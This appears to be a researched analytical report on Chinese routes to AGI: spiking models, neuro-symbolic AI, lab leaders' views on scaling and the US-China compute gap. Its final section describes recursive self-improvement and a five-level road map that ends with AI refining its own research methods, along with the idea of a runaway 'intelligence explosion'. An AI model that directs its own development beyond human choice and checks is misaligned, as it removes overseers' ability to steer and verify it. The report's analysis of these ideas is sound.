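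The main difficulty is that using a shared data centre doesn't automatically train a shared AI. A company might run its own small model there, keep its data private and contribute nothing to the common platform. The developers would need to show that experience of one task, such as gene sequencing, makes the platform better at an unrelated one, such as managing a building site. CSET calls the whole programme "embodied", but the word fits the industrial half only loosely, because its centrepiece is Zidong Taichu, a multimodal large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters.

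The simulator's virtual citizens behave as their designers think people behave, so an AI that learns from them will also learn the designers' mistakes. A fair test would be to use the simulator to forecast how people in Wuhan will respond to a new policy, then compare the forecast with what they do.

The government may want the simulator whether or not it leads to AGI. Zhu says its uses include early warning, managing very large cities and monitoring population flow. Hannas and colleagues see it as a system for supervising society, though Zhu plays down any link with the "city brain" software behind China's so-called safe cities. They also expect a national rollout, partly because a local institute has a slogan about "serving the whole country" and partly because China tends to try out technology in one city first.

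### Brain-inspired models at the Chinese Academy of Sciences

In an ordinary neural network, each artificial neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A *spiking* neuron builds up a charge and stays silent until the charge reaches a threshold. In a common version, which Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, take as their starting point, the charge v changes at each step t as follows:

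vₜ₊₁ = λvₜ − Vsₜ + xₜ₊₁

Here x is the new input, λ is the share of the charge that doesn't leak away, and V is the threshold. The spike sₜ is 1 if vₜ has reached V, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 1 and λ = 0.9, a first input of 0.6 produces no spike. A second input of 0.6 brings the charge to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.14, and the neuron fires.

Spikes can save energy in two ways. Because a spike has a value of 1, multiplying a weight by it can be replaced with adding the weight, and addition takes less energy. A specially designed chip can also leave a neuron idle until a spike arrives.

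Pan and colleagues, who work mainly at the academy's Institute of Automation, made their model less brain-like so they could build it at a large scale. Neurons that leak and fire over time are hard to train at scale on ordinary processors. The team removed the leak, let the firing threshold vary, and turned each signal into a whole number in a single step. Ordinary processors use that number directly, and only a special chip would expand it into spikes.

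Pan and colleagues also built SpikingBrain-7B from an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They changed its structure and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, which they put at under 2% of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch. That comparison leaves out the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba had already used. The result is good evidence that converting a model takes little additional data, but not that a brain-like model learns from less. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, the converted model scored 65.84 and the original 74.21.

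Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, made a similar conversion of the smaller Qwen3-4B. The efficiency claims in the two papers rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 26.5 times faster to begin answering, 1 million tokens (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B | Measurement |
| Over 100 times faster, 4 million tokens (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B | Extrapolation from shorter texts |
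| 97.7% less energy per calculation (2025) | 16-bit arithmetic | Estimate from published chip data |
| 85.2% less energy per calculation (2025) | 8-bit arithmetic | Estimate from published chip data |
| 10.13 times faster to begin answering, 4 million tokens (2026) | Qwen3-4B | Measurement |
| 46.5–48.1% less power (2026) | An 8-bit circuit | Simulation of a circuit design |

The speed gains in the table come from a change to attention, not from spikes. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes roughly four times as much work. The SpikingBrain models mostly keep a running summary of fixed size or look back at only part of the text, which loses detail. On RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, SpikingBrain2.0 scored 50.87 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 62.28 for Qwen3-4B.

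The energy figures do depend on spikes. In 2025 the team calculated that a signal took 1.13 spikes on average, and that each spike required one addition using 0.03 picojoules. That comes to about 0.034 picojoules per signal, compared with 1.5 for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. This covers only the arithmetic. Fetching weights from memory also takes energy, and only the 18.4% of channels that never fired would avoid it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed idealised hardware. When the team simulated a real circuit design in 2026, it saved a little under half the energy of 8-bit arithmetic. The two calculations measure slightly different things, but the later one is the better guide to what a chip might achieve.

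Even with all these savings, SpikingBrain2.0 would be a more efficient version of Qwen, and in some respects a weaker one. Its reasoning version almost matched Qwen's on MMLU, scoring 68.43 against 68.57. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, it scored 33.33 against 76.67. Further training with Qwen's reasoning model as its teacher raised this to 46.67. Pan and colleagues blame a shortage of hard problems in the training data, and they may be right. Efficient models are valuable to a country short of chips, and the team trained its 2025 models on hundreds of Chinese-made MetaX processors. But making LLMs more efficient is a route to AGI only for people who already think LLMs can lead to it.

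Others at the academy look to the brain for better ways of learning as well as for efficiency. Xu Bo directs the Institute of Automation and helped to supervise SpikingBrain. He and the neuroscientist Poo Muming have argued that rules modelled on biology could improve or even replace backpropagation, the standard way of tracing a network's error back to the parameters that caused it (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, 2025). SpikingBrain itself still learns by backpropagation.

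Zeng Yi, also of the Institute of Automation, believes that AI will be truly meaningful and beneficial to people only if it mirrors the brain's structure and the way evolution works. *BrainCog* (2022) presents his group's software, which uses spiking networks both to build AI and to simulate brains. It cites work on spiking networks that compose melodies, reason about causes and help a robot recognise its own body. These are closer to a new route than a converted Qwen is, but they are separate demonstrations, and only a single system that could do all of these tasks would show much about generality.

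### Third-generation AI at Tsinghua

Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Su Hang of Tsinghua want to combine the two main traditions of AI research. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation AI", 2020), they describe the first generation as symbolic AI. Its founders thought that a mind works by manipulating symbols according to rules about their form, as a pupil can rearrange an equation without knowing what x stands for. People have to write the rules for a symbolic program, but anyone can read and correct them. A medical program, for example, might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis".

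The second generation is neural networks, which learn from data and began to displace symbolic AI in the 1990s. A network could learn to recognise meningitis from thousands of patient records without written rules, but a doctor might not be able to find out why it gave a diagnosis. *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023, English version) argues that symbolic AI and neural networks each imitate the mind from only one side, and that neither can produce truly human behaviour alone.

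The third generation would use both. A network might turn a brain scan into numbers and then into a symbol such as "swelling", to which a written rule could apply. The translation into symbols is the hard part. If the network labels a shadow as swelling, the rules will give the wrong diagnosis even when applied correctly.

*Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* is a review article, so it sets out a research programme more than a system that could be tested against an LLM. The best evidence for joining neural networks to exact rules arguably comes from LLMs. As Hannas and colleagues point out, LLMs were poor at basic arithmetic, and developers could largely fix this by connecting them to specialised programs such as calculators.

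But this is also the best argument against needing a third generation. Developers got the benefit by adding a tool to an LLM, without a new theory of intelligence, and LLMs have meanwhile learned from text much of the knowledge that people had to write down for symbolic AI. Zhang and his co-authors could reply that people can check a written rule but have no guarantee that what an LLM has learned is correct. Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research, similarly wants to combine large models with physical laws and with knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them.

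### Large models with a different target

Huang Tiejun, BAAI's founder and former director, names three paths to AGI: models trained on big data with a lot of computing power, embodied models trained by reinforcement learning, and brain emulation. BAAI is best known for the first but is also heavily involved in the third, and Huang thinks AGI will have to integrate all three. He describes LLMs as "static" because they learn from previously collected data. He wants AI to process input from several senses at once, in real time.

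BAAI's work on world models is a step in that direction. A world model shown a cup sliding off a table, for example, should predict that the cup will fall. Emu3.5, which BAAI released in October 2025, extends the LLM's training task from text to pictures by predicting the next piece of a sequence that mixes the two. It learned mainly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos, so it still relies on the kind of big data Zhu Song-Chun wanted to get away from, though that data includes more than words.

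A model trained only on videos may still not learn how to act. A video of a woman pushing a cup shows what happened next, but not what would have happened if she had pushed it more gently or left it alone, and a robot has to choose between such possibilities. Practice in the world could supply this missing information, which is a good reason for Huang to want embodied training as well. Hannas and colleagues go further and hold that adding pictures, video and sound doesn't fundamentally make a language model more intelligent. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek would largely agree with them, but MiniMax would not.

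The Shanghai AI Laboratory is aiming first for a "specialised generalist", an AI that outperforms human experts in at least one field and keeps its broad abilities. Its director, Zhou Bowen, who spoke in 2024 of merging general and specialised models, describes this as the first milestone. In chemistry, it would combine the breadth of a chatbot, which can discuss the subject but makes mistakes a chemist would soon find, with the skill of a program that may predict reactions better than the chemist but can do nothing else. Such a system would be useful long before AGI.

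This target is easier to test than most definitions of AGI, because the laboratory can compare the system with experts in the chosen field. It may also be too easy to meet, since a system that is superb at chemistry and adequate elsewhere could need just as much work from its developers to become superb at law. BIGAI's researchers said that no fixed number of test tasks makes a system general, and the same is true of specialisms. A better sign of progress would be a system that needed less help to master each new field.

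### Is China hedging?

CSET argues that American companies have concentrated on LLMs and would have little to fall back on if LLMs stalled, while the Chinese state supports several routes. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former deputy science minister, called for China to explore general AI by multiple paths (多路径). The national AI plan of 2017 had already presented brain-inspired AI as one path, according to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*. The 2025 SpikingBrain paper acknowledges state funding, with grants from the academy, the national science foundation and a Beijing science programme.

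It is harder to judge how important these routes are, but the Beijing city plan of May 2023 gives some idea of official priorities. Four of the five items in its section on large models and other general AI concern LLMs. The fifth covers all the "new paths" (新路径), including embodied and brain-inspired AI.

CSET's count of publications shows that Chinese researchers know the weaknesses of LLMs, but not that they are moving away from them. Hannas and colleagues found 78 papers by searching for general AI together with LLMs, kept 63 as relevant, and highlighted 24 that address those weaknesses. They don't compare these with the total number of Chinese papers on LLMs, or with similar papers from other countries. Judging by the titles, only three of the 24 present brain-inspired methods. About eight survey language models or present ways to get more out of existing ones, such as more efficient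 fine-tuning.

Staff numbers support CSET's view somewhat more. BIGAI has premises for 1,000 people, according to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, and one of the Wuhan institutes planned a team of 200. DeepSeek had only a little over 300 staff when it released V4. However, the BIGAI and Wuhan figures are a building's capacity and a hiring plan, not headcounts, and the evidence on computing power points the other way. Pan and colleagues say that 32 Nvidia A100 processors could complete both SpikingBrain2.0 conversions within nine days. That would cost very little compared with what Alibaba plans to spend on cloud and AI infrastructure.

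The consultancy Sinolytics calls large models the dominant technological path to AGI in China. It also says the central government has not formally made AGI a policy goal. *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024) reports more LLM developers in China than anywhere else outside the big American platforms and a few Canadian and French companies.

None of this refutes CSET, since a hedge is normally smaller than the main bet. But it weakens CSET's suggestion that the variety may give China an advantage in reaching AGI. Hannas and colleagues draw a comparison with solar panels, where early state investment helped China win at least 75% of world production. But solar panels already worked, and Chinese companies made them better and cheaper, whereas nobody knows whether a spiking network or a simulated city can lead to AGI. A hedge should also work when the main bet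 fails, and SpikingBrain inherits its knowledge from Qwen, so it would probably run into the same limits.

Some Western researchers share these doubts about LLMs. François Chollet, who devised the original ARC puzzles, complained while at Google that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive now prominent in Chinese AI, credits his own scepticism to the American psychologist Gary Marcus. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in May 2024 that models like ChatGPT would not reach human intelligence. In September 2026 he still called LLMs "not a viable path" to human intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Like BAAI, he favours world models.

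China and the United States differ more in who funds other routes to AGI than in who believes in them, but the difference is less clear-cut than CSET's contrast between state and market implies. Before Zhu Song-Chun returned to Beijing, his research at UCLA received several grants from DARPA and other parts of the American defence department.

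## Do Chinese labs believe that scaling leads to AGI?

The heads of China's main AI labs believe that models will keep improving as developers train them with more computing power. None of those quoted below has said that this alone will produce AGI. They disagree about whether more chips are the best thing to buy next, and most can't get as many as they want.

People who say they "believe in scaling" may mean any of three things: that more compute still improves models, that more compute used with present methods will be enough for AGI, or that compute is the best use of additional money. A lab can hold the first belief without holding the other two. Zhu Song-Chun, who thinks LLMs are the wrong foundation, rejects the second, and some people who build LLMs also doubt it.

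### What ten times the compute buys

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from limited model size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from limited data. The constants A and B set the size of these two errors, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues found a to be about 0.34 and b about 0.28.

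Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. With these exponents, the best use of ten times as much compute is to make the model about 2.8 times larger and train it on about 3.5 times as much text. Both extra errors then shrink by the same factor, 10 to the power −ab/(a + b), or about 0.70. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible error (everything except E), and a hundred times removes about 51%. In a 2024 replication attempt, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated somewhat different exponents, which would make these figures about 34% and 56%.

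The effect on the total error is much smaller. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test its findings, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its error under the formula is about 1.94, of which 1.69 is E. Ten times the compute would reduce the total to about 1.86.

This curve can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because it doesn't show what a model can do at a given error. A small drop in error might come from slightly better guesses about punctuation or from learning to follow a proof. The formula also covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning or the extra computing a model does when it reasons at length before answering.

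### Tang and Yang on the same curve

The fullest discussion of scaling by Chinese lab leaders took place at AGI-Next, the summit at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026. The main speakers were Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu; Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive of Moonshot; Lin Junyang, head of technology for Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent (The Standard, *AI trend shifts from simple chat to intelligent agents*). Lin announced in March that he was stepping down from Qwen. DeepSeek did not send anyone to the summit.

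Tang accepted that scaling still works. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said it "does bring gains and raises the upper bound of intelligence" and that Zhipu would probably continue with it. But he also called it a "lazy approach", according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), and objected mainly to its cost. He said training data had perhaps grown from 10 to 30 terabytes in early 2025 and might grow to 100, but a lab could spend one or two billion on this and get very little back.

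The formula supports Tang. Going from 10 to 30 terabytes cuts the error due to lack of data by about 26%, and going from 30 to 100 cuts what remains of it by about 29%. But the second step takes 70 extra terabytes while the first takes only 20, so each terabyte in the second step removes less than a quarter as much error. Tang wants labs to measure this return, which he calls "intelligence efficiency", and to look for methods that improve it.

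Tang thought reinforcement learning was running into a similar problem. More of it still helped, but less than in 2024. It works best on tasks where a machine can check the answer, and he said these were gradually running out. People still have to judge whether a web page looks good, for example, and more chips would not change that.

Tang doesn't think present methods are enough for AGI. He said people are far ahead of models at combining information from different senses, remembering and continuing to learn, and reflecting on themselves. He was confident that a fundamentally new paradigm for making models more intelligent would emerge in 2026. Four months later Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that nobody had yet made continual learning work.

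Yang sounded far more enthusiastic about the same curve. He called the scaling law the "first principle" behind every large model since 2019 and described it as a way to convert energy into intelligence. He also said a model's error falls "linearly" with more compute, data and parameters. The fall is linear on a graph with logarithmic axes, where each step along the bottom means ten times as much compute. In ordinary units the gains keep shrinking, as Tang said.

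Yang was most concerned about running out of text. High-quality writing on the internet grows more slowly than developers' need for it, so D will eventually stop growing and labs will have to train models to learn more from each token. Moonshot worked on the *optimiser*, the rule that decides how to adjust the parameters after each error. Most labs had used one called Adam since 2014. Moonshot found that another optimiser, Muon, could reach the same error with half the data. In the formula, this is like doubling D, which would cut the error due to lack of data by about 18%.

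Training with the Muon optimizer became unstable as Moonshot scaled up towards its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 model. Some values in the attention mechanism grew so large that they risked ruining the training run. Moonshot fixed this by automatically scaling those values down when they passed a limit, and K2 then trained smoothly on 15 trillion tokens. More efficient methods can therefore reduce the compute a lab needs, but the lab still needs many chips to find out whether a method that works in a small experiment also works in a large one.

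Yang's other interest was long texts. He pointed out that the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, predicts the first hundred tokens of a text no better than the older LSTM design. It predicts better only as the text gets longer, and this advantage matters for an agent that has to keep track of hours of work. Moonshot's Kimi Linear changes the attention mechanism to handle a million tokens 6 to 10 times faster, and Yang claimed it also gives better results than ordinary attention.

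Of the four, Yang came closest to saying that the present approach leads to AGI. He expects the field to reach it first with models that have learned a great deal in pre-training, and only later with systems that start from almost nothing. But he wants to rework many of the underlying techniques along the way. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, he said that scaling no longer meant just adding resources, according to Huanqiu. He argued that standard techniques eight or nine years old had become obstacles to scaling.

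### Lin, Yao and Liang on what is missing

Lin was more hopeful than Tang about reinforcement learning. He thought it was still in its early days because nobody had yet given it enough compute, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026). He also expected labs to get much better agents by continuing to make their models more capable, for example through scaling. But he agreed that the next paradigm would be models that learn by themselves, so he doesn't seem to think more compute is enough either.

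Yao saw no sign of a slowdown in the value of models to businesses. He said developers serving businesses needed little radical innovation. They could make models larger in pre-training and then train them carefully on real tasks, and the models would get smarter and earn more. But he thought extra money would be better spent on fitting models into companies' work, which could bring companies 10 or even 100 times the return without a smarter model. He said the most meaningful thing China could do at this stage was teach people to use the tools they already had.

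Yao thought that self-learning, a possible successor to present methods, was limited more by the choice of task and reward than by the algorithm. He asked what a self-learning model announced in 2027 would have to do to convince people. It might run a profitable trading system or solve a scientific problem that humans had failed to solve, but nobody had decided what would count. He still seemed to hold this view in June, when, according to Sun (2026), he said AI's main job was moving from finding methods to finding problems.

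Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors in May 2026, "We believe in scaling" (我们相信Scaling). He added that a larger scale would certainly give better results, according to Phoenix's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) ("Contents of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting revealed"). DeepSeek's models are their present size because its chips don't allow larger ones. The company hasn't reached the upper limit of scaling, so Liang can't say from experience where it lies.

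These words come from the leaked transcript, which is now more credible. 李 and 温 (2026) reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng talk about in a closed meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?") that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed that the content was genuine.

Liang doesn't think scaling is enough, because a larger model that can't keep learning still couldn't replace an employee. According to ChinaTalk, his central thesis is that automated learning inevitably leads to general intelligence.

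All these speakers believe that more compute still helps, as does Eddie Wu of Alibaba. They differ on the other two questions:

| Speaker | Are present methods enough for AGI? | Best use of the next yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No: models also need memory, continual learning and combined senses | Methods that gain more intelligence for each unit spent |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | Probably not without a new architecture, though he expects pre-trained models to get there first | Better optimisers and attention, used at large scale |
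| Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba | No: models also need to learn by themselves | By implication, compute for research |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | No: a new paradigm has to come first | Putting existing models to work and teaching people to use them |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | No: models also need continual learning | Chips for larger models, plus research that needs few chips |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | No: models also need raw data from the world and ways to improve themselves | Data centres and larger models |

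### How large is the compute gap?

Lin estimated that American compute was 10 to 100 times "ours", without saying whether he meant China's or Alibaba's. He was more troubled that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while serving existing customers took up most of his own team's.

According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-character financing meeting, best quotations"), Liang told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was chasing American labs with a twentieth of their compute. That ratio is within Lin's range. The blurb of Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) ("A record of Liang Wenfeng's talk, from a WeChat group") mistakenly gives the 20,000 as a figure for all of China. If the exponents from 2022 still hold, a lab that used DeepSeek's methods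 with twenty times DeepSeek's compute could remove about 37% of the reducible error.

He also blamed the shortage for much of the gap in talent, since researchers learn less when they can run only a few experiments. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he called computing power the biggest constraint and hoped to buy chips at a reasonable price so he wouldn't have to make his own. He thought software for Chinese-made chips was no longer a serious obstacle, and that the remaining problem was making enough of the chips.

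Yao named chip production capacity, especially lithography, and the software for using chips as the main hardware bottlenecks. Lithography is the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon, and the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which can't sell its best models to China. Yao saw electricity as a Chinese strength.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in September 2026 that electricity is useless for AI without chips to use it, and that China is still far behind in advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps a little because cheap power can make less efficient chips affordable to run.

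Lin wondered whether being poor might have advantages. Rich labs waste chips on models that turn out to be useless, he said, while poor ones have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. He would like the next model and the next chip to be designed together. Alibaba's chip team needed three years to produce a chip, so in 2021 it asked him whether models would still use the Transformer design by then. Lin replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The Transformer was still standard five years later, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

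### Can a Chinese company take the lead?

The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a "dangerous question" and, when pressed for a number, said 20%, which he considered "already very optimistic".

News reports made Lin sound more pessimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his estimate as less than 20%, but both translations of the panel give it as 20%. The summary in Wallstreetcn describes an "industry consensus" that the chance of leading in new paradigms may not exceed 20%. In the translations, Lin is the only panellist who gave a number, and the question was about the leading company rather than new paradigms.

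Yao thought the probability was "quite high" but gave no figure. The Decoder reports that he considered three to five years a realistic time for China to catch up, though that period came from the moderator's question. He said that to repeat their success in electric vehicles, Chinese teams would need enough chips, as well as business customers at home or abroad willing to pay for the best models.

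He was more worried about a shortage of people willing to start new paradigms. He said pre-training is hard, but once somebody had shown that it worked, Chinese researchers were confident they could master it within months. Few would choose to work on long-term memory or continual learning, he said, because nobody knows whether either is possible. He thought part of the difference was experience, since OpenAI began this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023. He also thought Chinese labs cared too much about leaderboards, and praised DeepSeek for caring less.

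Yao named OpenAI when asked which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027. This is hard to reconcile with his optimism if AGI requires a new paradigm, as he seems to think. A Chinese company could still take the lead by improving somebody else's invention, but it would have to do so before the inventor got too far ahead. If the inventor's AI could speed up its own development, the few months that copying usually takes might be too long.

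Tang gave no odds, but he told the summit that China's success with open models might have given people a false impression, because most American models are closed and the gap might even be widening. In Geopolitechs' summary, he says only that the gap "may not have narrowed". Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) attributes the warning that it might be widening to the speakers in general.

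Tang did see hope in younger Chinese researchers, who he thinks are much more willing to take risks than his own generation. But many of the best work abroad. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them still did in 2025.

In May, Liang predicted more modestly that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones in 2026, but added that this would still not be AGI.

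### Why is the lag only a few months?

Chinese models are closer in capability to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. The estimate wasn't specific to Chinese models, but nearly all the best open models were Chinese by then.

Li Guangmi told the panel that compute at each leading model company grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute is one year behind, and a company with a hundredth is two years behind. DeepSeek, with a twentieth, would be about 16 months behind. Liang himself estimated the lag at 12 to 18 months, according to 凤凰网. According to its other report, DeepSeek hopes to cut the lag to six months or even three.

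Copying probably explains much of the difference between 16 months and four. An American lab might run twenty experiments to find one idea that works, while a Chinese lab that reads about that idea needs far fewer. The Chinese lab can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called *distillation*, which some people in Washington want to restrict. Neither shortcut would help a lab overtake the leader, because both depend on another lab's earlier work.

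Better methods also save compute, as Moonshot's work on Muon shows. The compute gap covers everything a company does, including serving customers and running experiments that fail, so the gap between the final training runs of two competing models may be much smaller.

The lag may also be longer than it looks. Epoch can compare only models that people outside the labs can test, and an American company may have a stronger one in-house. If Yao is right about leaderboards, Chinese models may also do better on tests than in use. He also said that a small difference matters commercially. If a strong model gets eight or nine of an engineer's ten daily tasks right and a weaker one gets five or six, the engineer can't tell which of the weaker model's answers are right and has to check them all.

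A four-month lag is large at the pace people at the summit expected. Li said they hoped that during 2026 agents would go from doing one or two days of human work to doing one or two weeks of it, roughly a fivefold increase. At that rate, an agent four months ahead could handle jobs about 70% longer. Qian cites a similar lag of a few months as evidence that China is nowhere near catching up, while others find it alarmingly short.

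The lag could grow if labs shift compute from pre-training to post-training. Qian quotes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training will use only 7% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, would use 55%, up from 5%. Chinese and American labs mostly pre-train on the same internet data, but post-training needs specialised data and practice environments, and the Chinese industry that supplies these is much younger than its American counterpart. Tang remarked that checkable tasks are running out, and this may therefore happen to Zhipu sooner than to OpenAI.

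### Western labs disagree too

The belief that progress depends almost entirely on compute is easier to find in America. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He thought that people could spend arbitrary amounts of money and get predictable gains. Tang could accept this logarithmic relationship and still object to the expense.

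Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that he still believed, as he had written in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs such as compute, data and training time. He thought models might not need continual learning to do most of what people want, because they can learn so much from a long prompt. Liang believes the opposite, and this is probably the most important technical disagreement between a leading Chinese lab and a leading American one.

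Others in the West sound more like Tang. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that developers must push scaling to the maximum because it would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own company, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. Yann LeCun doesn't think LLMs of any size will reach human intelligence.

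Some people on each side therefore think scaling alone is not enough. But Altman and Amodei lead companies that can test their belief by buying far more compute, and no Chinese speaker at the summit led such a company.

### A theory of intelligence or a shortage of chips?

A lab with few chips would find it convenient to believe that more chips won't lead to AGI. That doesn't make the belief false or insincere, but it is a reason to look for evidence of whether the lab holds it for technical reasons or because it lacks chips.

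Some of the doubts predate the chip shortage. Tang told the summit that in 2019 he had drawn up a plan for the next 30 years of AGI research, and that the work still ahead included memory and consciousness. In 2020 his team sketched a system with separate parts for quick answers, slow reasoning and learning by itself. Both the plan and the sketch came before the American chip controls of October 2022. This is Tang's own recollection, but it suggests that his list of missing abilities comes from a theory of how minds work. His call for "intelligence efficiency" seems more likely to be a response to the shortage.

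Yang's argument depends on a shortage of text that American labs also face. Running out of good data would limit a company with a million chips at least as much as one with 20,000, since the larger company would have more idle chips. Lin, by contrast, openly described the search for efficiency as a necessity for poor labs that rich ones have little incentive to pursue.

Liang's views are the best evidence that doubts about scaling don't simply come from a shortage of chips. Few people have more reason to say that compute is overrated, yet he says that larger models are certainly better and that only a lack of chips stops him from building them. His doubts are about learning on the job. Sutskever and LeCun have similar doubts, despite having good access to chips.

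How the labs use additional chips will be better evidence of what they believe about scaling than what they say now. In January Lin complained that customers used up most of his compute, and by September Alibaba was planning models up to four times as large as its biggest. This suggests that Alibaba had always wanted to scale, though it also has an interest in promoting its data centres. At Zhipu, Tang's talk of efficiency would look like an adaptation to scarce chips if he received ten times as many and used most of them for a bigger version of the same model. It would look like a conviction if he used them for memory and continual learning instead.

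American labs are testing scaling with more compute than Chinese labs can afford. If their larger models begin to learn a job over several months without a new method, Tang and Liang will have been wrong about what is missing. If the models keep improving on exams but still need to be fully briefed every day, the doubts about scaling will look well founded, whatever prompted them. Outsiders may find the result hard to interpret, because a lab that succeeds will probably have changed its methods as well as increased its compute, and it may not disclose how much each contributed.

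## How far do they expect AI to take over its own development?

Leaders at several Chinese labs expect AI to do most of the work of building its successors, and a road map by Chinese researchers ends with AI improving the methods of AI research. Neither the leaders nor the researchers say when this will happen. The agents that Chinese companies have described so far are much more limited. They do a large share of a well-defined engineering job, while people choose the job and build the checks for whether the agent succeeded.

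### Why self-improvement became central in 2026

In 1965 the British mathematician Jack Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a runaway cycle in which machines keep improving themselves. Chinese executives had mostly placed self-improvement near the end of their roadmaps, as Eddie Wu did with "self-iteration", Alibaba's third stage, but in 2026 they began to describe it as current work. In March Luo Fuli, the lead developer of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum that she expected "self-evolution" to be AI's main trend over the following twelve months. She said developers could already see an "implementable and actionable path" to it (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

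American companies then drew more attention to the subject. In June, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. That report popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. By September, OpenAI was using the abbreviation without explaining it, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, suggested that RSI was the company's "new AGI".

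Chow describes a common belief that the first company or country to achieve recursive self-improvement would leave its competitors far behind. This particularly worries Chinese labs, which usually need a few months to copy each advance.

Efficiency is another reason for their interest. The road map argues that automated research could shorten development and reduce the labour and computing needed to build a model, which is attractive to labs short of both chips and experienced researchers. But it also acknowledges that RSI could itself take enormous amounts of computing power, and would be pointless if developing and testing each successor took more resources than the improvement justified. An agent can propose a hundred changes to a model overnight, but the lab still has to train a hundred small models to find out which ones work. Self-improvement is therefore more certain to save researchers'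 time than to save chips, and a lab with few chips will get less out of the same agent.

### The five levels

The road map is *The Last AI Built by Humans*, by Duan and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they posted it on 10 September 2026, before peer review, while CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* gives the date as 17 September. Both days were Thursdays, so an editor probably matched "Thursday" to the wrong date.

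Duan and colleagues rank systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. The table adds an invented example of a lab that wants its model to write better database code.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out an improvement procedure that engineers designed | Runs the engineers' training recipe |
| 2 | Chooses how to improve | Changes the scoring of answers instead of adding data |
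| 3 | Decides what new information or experience it needs | Notices that it handles slow queries badly and sets up practice on them |
| 4 | Adapts after deployment | Adjusts when customers move to a different database |
| 5 | Keeps refining the methods used to improve AI | Finds that its small experiments give misleading results, designs better ones and passes the new method on |
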